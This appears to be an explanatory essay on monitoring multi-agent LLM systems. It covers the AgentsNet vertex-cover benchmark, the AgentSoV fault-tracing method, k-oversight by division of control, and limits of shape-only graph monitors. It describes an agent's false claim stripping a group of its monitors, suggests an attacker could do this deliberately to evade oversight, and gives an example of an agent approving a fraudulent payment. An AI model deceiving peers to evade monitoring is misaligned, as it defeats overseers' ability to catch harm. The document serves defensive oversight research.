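An operator with a map of the network can compute a vertex cover with ordinary software. *AgentsNet*, a coordination test from July 2025, examines the harder case in which nobody has a map and the agents have to choose the cover themselves. The paper suggests that the agents in the cover could act as monitors aware of every interaction.

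Each agent knows how many agents there are and the names of its own neighbours. The prompt asks the agents to choose coordinators so that "whenever two agents communicate at least one of them is a coordinator". Every coordinator must also have at least one neighbour that isn't one, which rules out members that the cover doesn't need. After a fixed number of rounds of messages, each agent answers whether it is a coordinator, "Yes" or "No". (The caption of the paper's overview figure describes a dominating set instead, which shows how easily the two are confused.)

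A correct answer doesn't have to be the smallest cover. In a star of 100 agents, the 99 leaves are a valid answer because removing any of them would leave a link uncovered, even though the hub alone would also cover every link.

The main test used 27 networks with 4, 8 or 16 agents. The agents had four, five or six rounds of messages to choose a cover, depending on network size. In an easier task, they only had to agree on 0 or 1, and the number of rounds was one more than twice the longest distance between any two agents. The score is the share of runs in which the whole group got the answer exactly right.

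| | Vertex cover | Agreeing on 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.07 | 0.85 |

Most models did worse with 8 and 16 agents than with 4. A separate test used only Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 to 100 agents, and scores on all five of the benchmark's tasks fell to nearly zero at 100. All ten models came out by mid-2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

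Part of the decline with size comes from the scoring, because one wrong answer fails the whole group. If every agent had an independent 95% chance of answering correctly, the group would succeed 81% of the time with 4 agents, 44% with 16 and 0.6% with 100.

The researchers also give partial credit:

score = (share of links covered) · (1 − unnecessary coordinators / all coordinators)

The score falls when links go unwatched or when coordinators are unnecessary, meaning that all their neighbours are coordinators too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.92 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.63. But the score is a poor measure of oversight. In the seven-agent graph, choosing only C and E leaves two links, a quarter of the total, unwatched and scores 0.75. Choosing A, B, C, E and F covers every link but scores only 0.60, because A and B both count as unnecessary. An operator would much rather run one extra monitor than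 leave those two links unwatched.

One failed run with o4-mini shows how a group can lose its monitors. Four agents formed a complete graph, so three of them had to be coordinators for every link to have one. Three agents had worked this out when the fourth, Jeremy, told everyone in the last round that the graph was a star with Jeremy at the centre and as the only coordinator needed. Two agents believed this and stepped down. The third, Danielle, noticed the contradiction and kept to the earlier plan, in which it was not a coordinator. That left Jeremy as the only coordinator, and three of the six links had none.

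Jeremy's claim was apparently a mistake, and the benchmark has no hostile agents. But an attacker that wanted to avoid oversight could make the same claim on purpose. The researchers found that agents generally accept what their neighbours tell them, so a system that lets its agents choose their own monitors would need an independent way to check the network's shape.

### Measuring a few stages

Tracing a fault afterwards may require far less than full coverage, because later outputs often carry signs of earlier errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method from manufacturing, where engineers decide which points on a production line need sensors. They divide a run into stages, such as retrieving facts, analysing them and writing the answer, and model it with two equations:

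x_k = F · x_(k−1) + B · u_k + H · z_k + noise

y_k = C · x_k + noise

The hidden state of the work after stage k is x_k, a short list of numbers. The stage's input is u_k, and z_k is a fault that starts at that stage. A monitor can see only y_k, which it computes from the stage's output. For example, y_k could be a count of failed tool calls or a numerical summary of the text. The matrix F determines how much of a fault carries over to the next stage.

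The researchers fit the model to runs without faults. When a new run fails, they compare its outputs with the model's predictions and look for the stage where a fault would best explain all the deviations together. If the matrices are the same at every stage, a fault at stage k appears in the output of a later stage l as

C · F^(l−k) · H · z_k

To choose which outputs to measure on a limited budget, the method maximises the logarithm of a determinant. This favours outputs that respond strongly to faults and respond to different faults in different ways. Suppose a fault can start in either retrieval or reasoning. The retrieval output responds to the two faults with strengths of 1 and 0, the reasoning output with 0.5 and 1, and the final answer with 0.4 and 0.8. With equal noise, the determinants for each pair of outputs are

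retrieval and reasoning: (1 · 1 − 0 · 0.5)² = 1

retrieval and final answer: (1 · 0.8 − 0 · 0.4)² = 0.64

reasoning and final answer: (0.5 · 0.8 − 1 · 0.4)² = 0

The last pair can't separate the two faults, because the final answer just repeats the reasoning output at 80% strength. The best pair is retrieval and reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on two sets of recorded runs. BFCL has 103 failed runs of a single tool-using agent, and Magentic-One has 54 failed runs of an orchestrator and three specialists. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method identified the right stage when it had access to all the stages.

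| | BFCL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.5, given the whole run | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| AgentSoV | 37.5 | 39.3 |

On Magentic-One, measuring 10% of the stages was enough to trace failures as accurately as measuring all of them. BFCL needed broader coverage. Even with all stages measured, the method identifies the wrong stage in about three out of five failures.

The Magentic-One result is also surprising because a tenth of the stages in a typical run may be a single stage. A random guess is right 13.6% of the time, which suggests about seven possible stages. One output could be enough if faults usually start in the same few places, because the method could then do well without tracing much. We can't rule this out, because the researchers compare the method with random guesses but not with always naming the most common faulty stage. There are also only 54 failures,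 so each one changes the accuracy by almost two points.

Where the measurements are taken matters because an input's influence fades over later stages. In the model fitted to Magentic-One, removing the input just before a faulty stage changes that stage's predicted output by 0.40 on average. For inputs two, three and four stages earlier, the change is 0.25, 0.22 and 0.13. On BFCL, influence fades less steadily.

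More measurements can make tracing less accurate. The researchers hid one agent's outputs at a time, including in a third dataset, AEGIS, where five agents make ten calls per run. Accuracy fell most when they hid the web-browsing agent in Magentic-One or the fourth agent in AEGIS, but it rose when they hid the first or fifth agent in AEGIS. Watching an extra agent can never lower oversight reach, but its outputs can obscure the pattern a tracing method relies on.

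### Seeing a decision and being able to stop it

A monitor may see every message and still have no way to prevent harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines oversight by what agents can prevent. Its graph has a node for each possible situation and an edge for each choice that leads from one situation to another. At each node, one agent controls the choice. Some of the final nodes are harmful.

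An agent counts as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided harm whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if every path from the start to a harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

Suppose agents A and B handle a payment that would go to a fraudster. A decides first, and B sees A's decision. If both must approve the payment, either can stop it by refusing. Harm occurs only if both approve, so both are responsible and the system has 2-oversight.

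Now suppose either agent can release the payment alone. If A releases it, B can't stop it. A could refuse, but that wouldn't guarantee safety, because B could still release it. Nobody is responsible on this path, so the system doesn't even have 1-oversight. Yet the two agents can exchange the same messages in both versions, and a monitor with a reach of 100% would then see no difference in the message graph.

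One of Mohsen and Naumov's examples shows the same gap. Three factories take turns dumping waste into one of three lakes, but each factory can use only two of them. The fish die in any lake that receives waste from two factories. If the first factory chooses lake A and the second chooses lake C, the third can't prevent harm, because it can choose only A or C. The second could have chosen B, but the third could then still have chosen A. No factory has a strategy that guarantees safety, even though each sees the earlier choices. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always save the fish, so the system has 1-oversight.

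They prove that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough to achieve it. Their method gives each situation a number, which is roughly how many separate wrong choices it would take to make harm unavoidable. Situations in which harm is already certain get 0, and the method works backwards from there. k-oversight is possible exactly when every starting situation has a number of at least k. One agent then takes all decisions numbered 1, another all those numbered 2, and so on up to k. In the payment that needs two approvals, A's decision is numbered 2 and B's is numbered 1. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the decision graph grows, but the number of possible situations for a group of LLM agents may be enormous.

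With 2-oversight, one rogue agent can't cause harm alone as long as the others know which situation they are in, recognise where it could lead, and use their chances to prevent harm. This doesn't help if A and B are copies of the same model and the same false invoice fools both. Watching messages and dividing control are therefore complementary, since a monitor could warn B that the invoice is false, but B must have the power to refuse the payment to stop it.

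### What the shape alone can't show

A monitor that sees the complete graph can still miss harm that doesn't change the graph's shape. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AgentSoV, prove a limit of this kind in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*. Their graph records events over time, such as actions and the documents they produce, rather than which agents communicate.

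The theorem concerns two properties. Work is sound if every claim that later decisions depend on can be traced to recorded actions and valid evidence. Assignments are stable if no other available agent would do a task better than the assigned agent by more than a set margin. A monitor is sound if it never certifies a run that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every run that has it.

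Consider two runs in which an agent checks an invoice before another pays it:

```
invoice → order lookup → approval → payment
```

In the first run, the lookup finds a matching order. In the second, it finds none, but the checking agent approves the invoice anyway and the money goes to a fraudster. Without labels, both graphs are four events in a row, so every centrality score, path length and clustering coefficient is the same. A monitor that uses only the unlabeled graph must therefore give both runs the same verdict. It is unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it certifies neither.

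The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The monitor sees only the unlabelled shape, without names, roles, text or evidence.
- The runs it may encounter include at least one pair with the same shape, of which one has the property and the other doesn't.
- The monitor must be both sound and complete, so even one error counts as failure.

The theorem's argument extends to harm and any other property that can differ between two runs of the same shape, and it applies to message graphs as well as event graphs. In Zhu's experiment, for example, safe and unsafe recommendations travelled along the same link.

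A graph measure can still identify systems or links with a higher risk, and an operator can then read the messages there. Designers can also make some kinds of harm visible in the graph. If the software requires a lookup before every payment, a simple check of the graph will find any payment without one. The check would still miss the fraudulent payment in the example, because that run included a lookup. To catch it, the monitor needs the result of the lookup.

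Zhang and colleagues therefore extend the event graph with a record of what work remains and who is responsible for it, and with links from each claim about that work to its evidence. They tested the extended graph with teams of three agents, in controlled simulations and with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The scores are the weighted share of the required work that was correct at the end.

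| | Simulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four settings with less information | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| Full record, observation only | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record, with auditing | 0.789 | 0.667 |

The first row has an advantage because it takes the best of four results. Still, the full record didn't improve the work when the monitor only observed. In the auditing version, the monitor sent its diagnosis to an agent authorised to make repairs, and rejected repairs that failed its checks. The two versions had the same information, so the improvement came from the feedback and the checks. The language model only chose from a limited set of prepared options, so the size of the gain may not carry over to agents that plan their own work.
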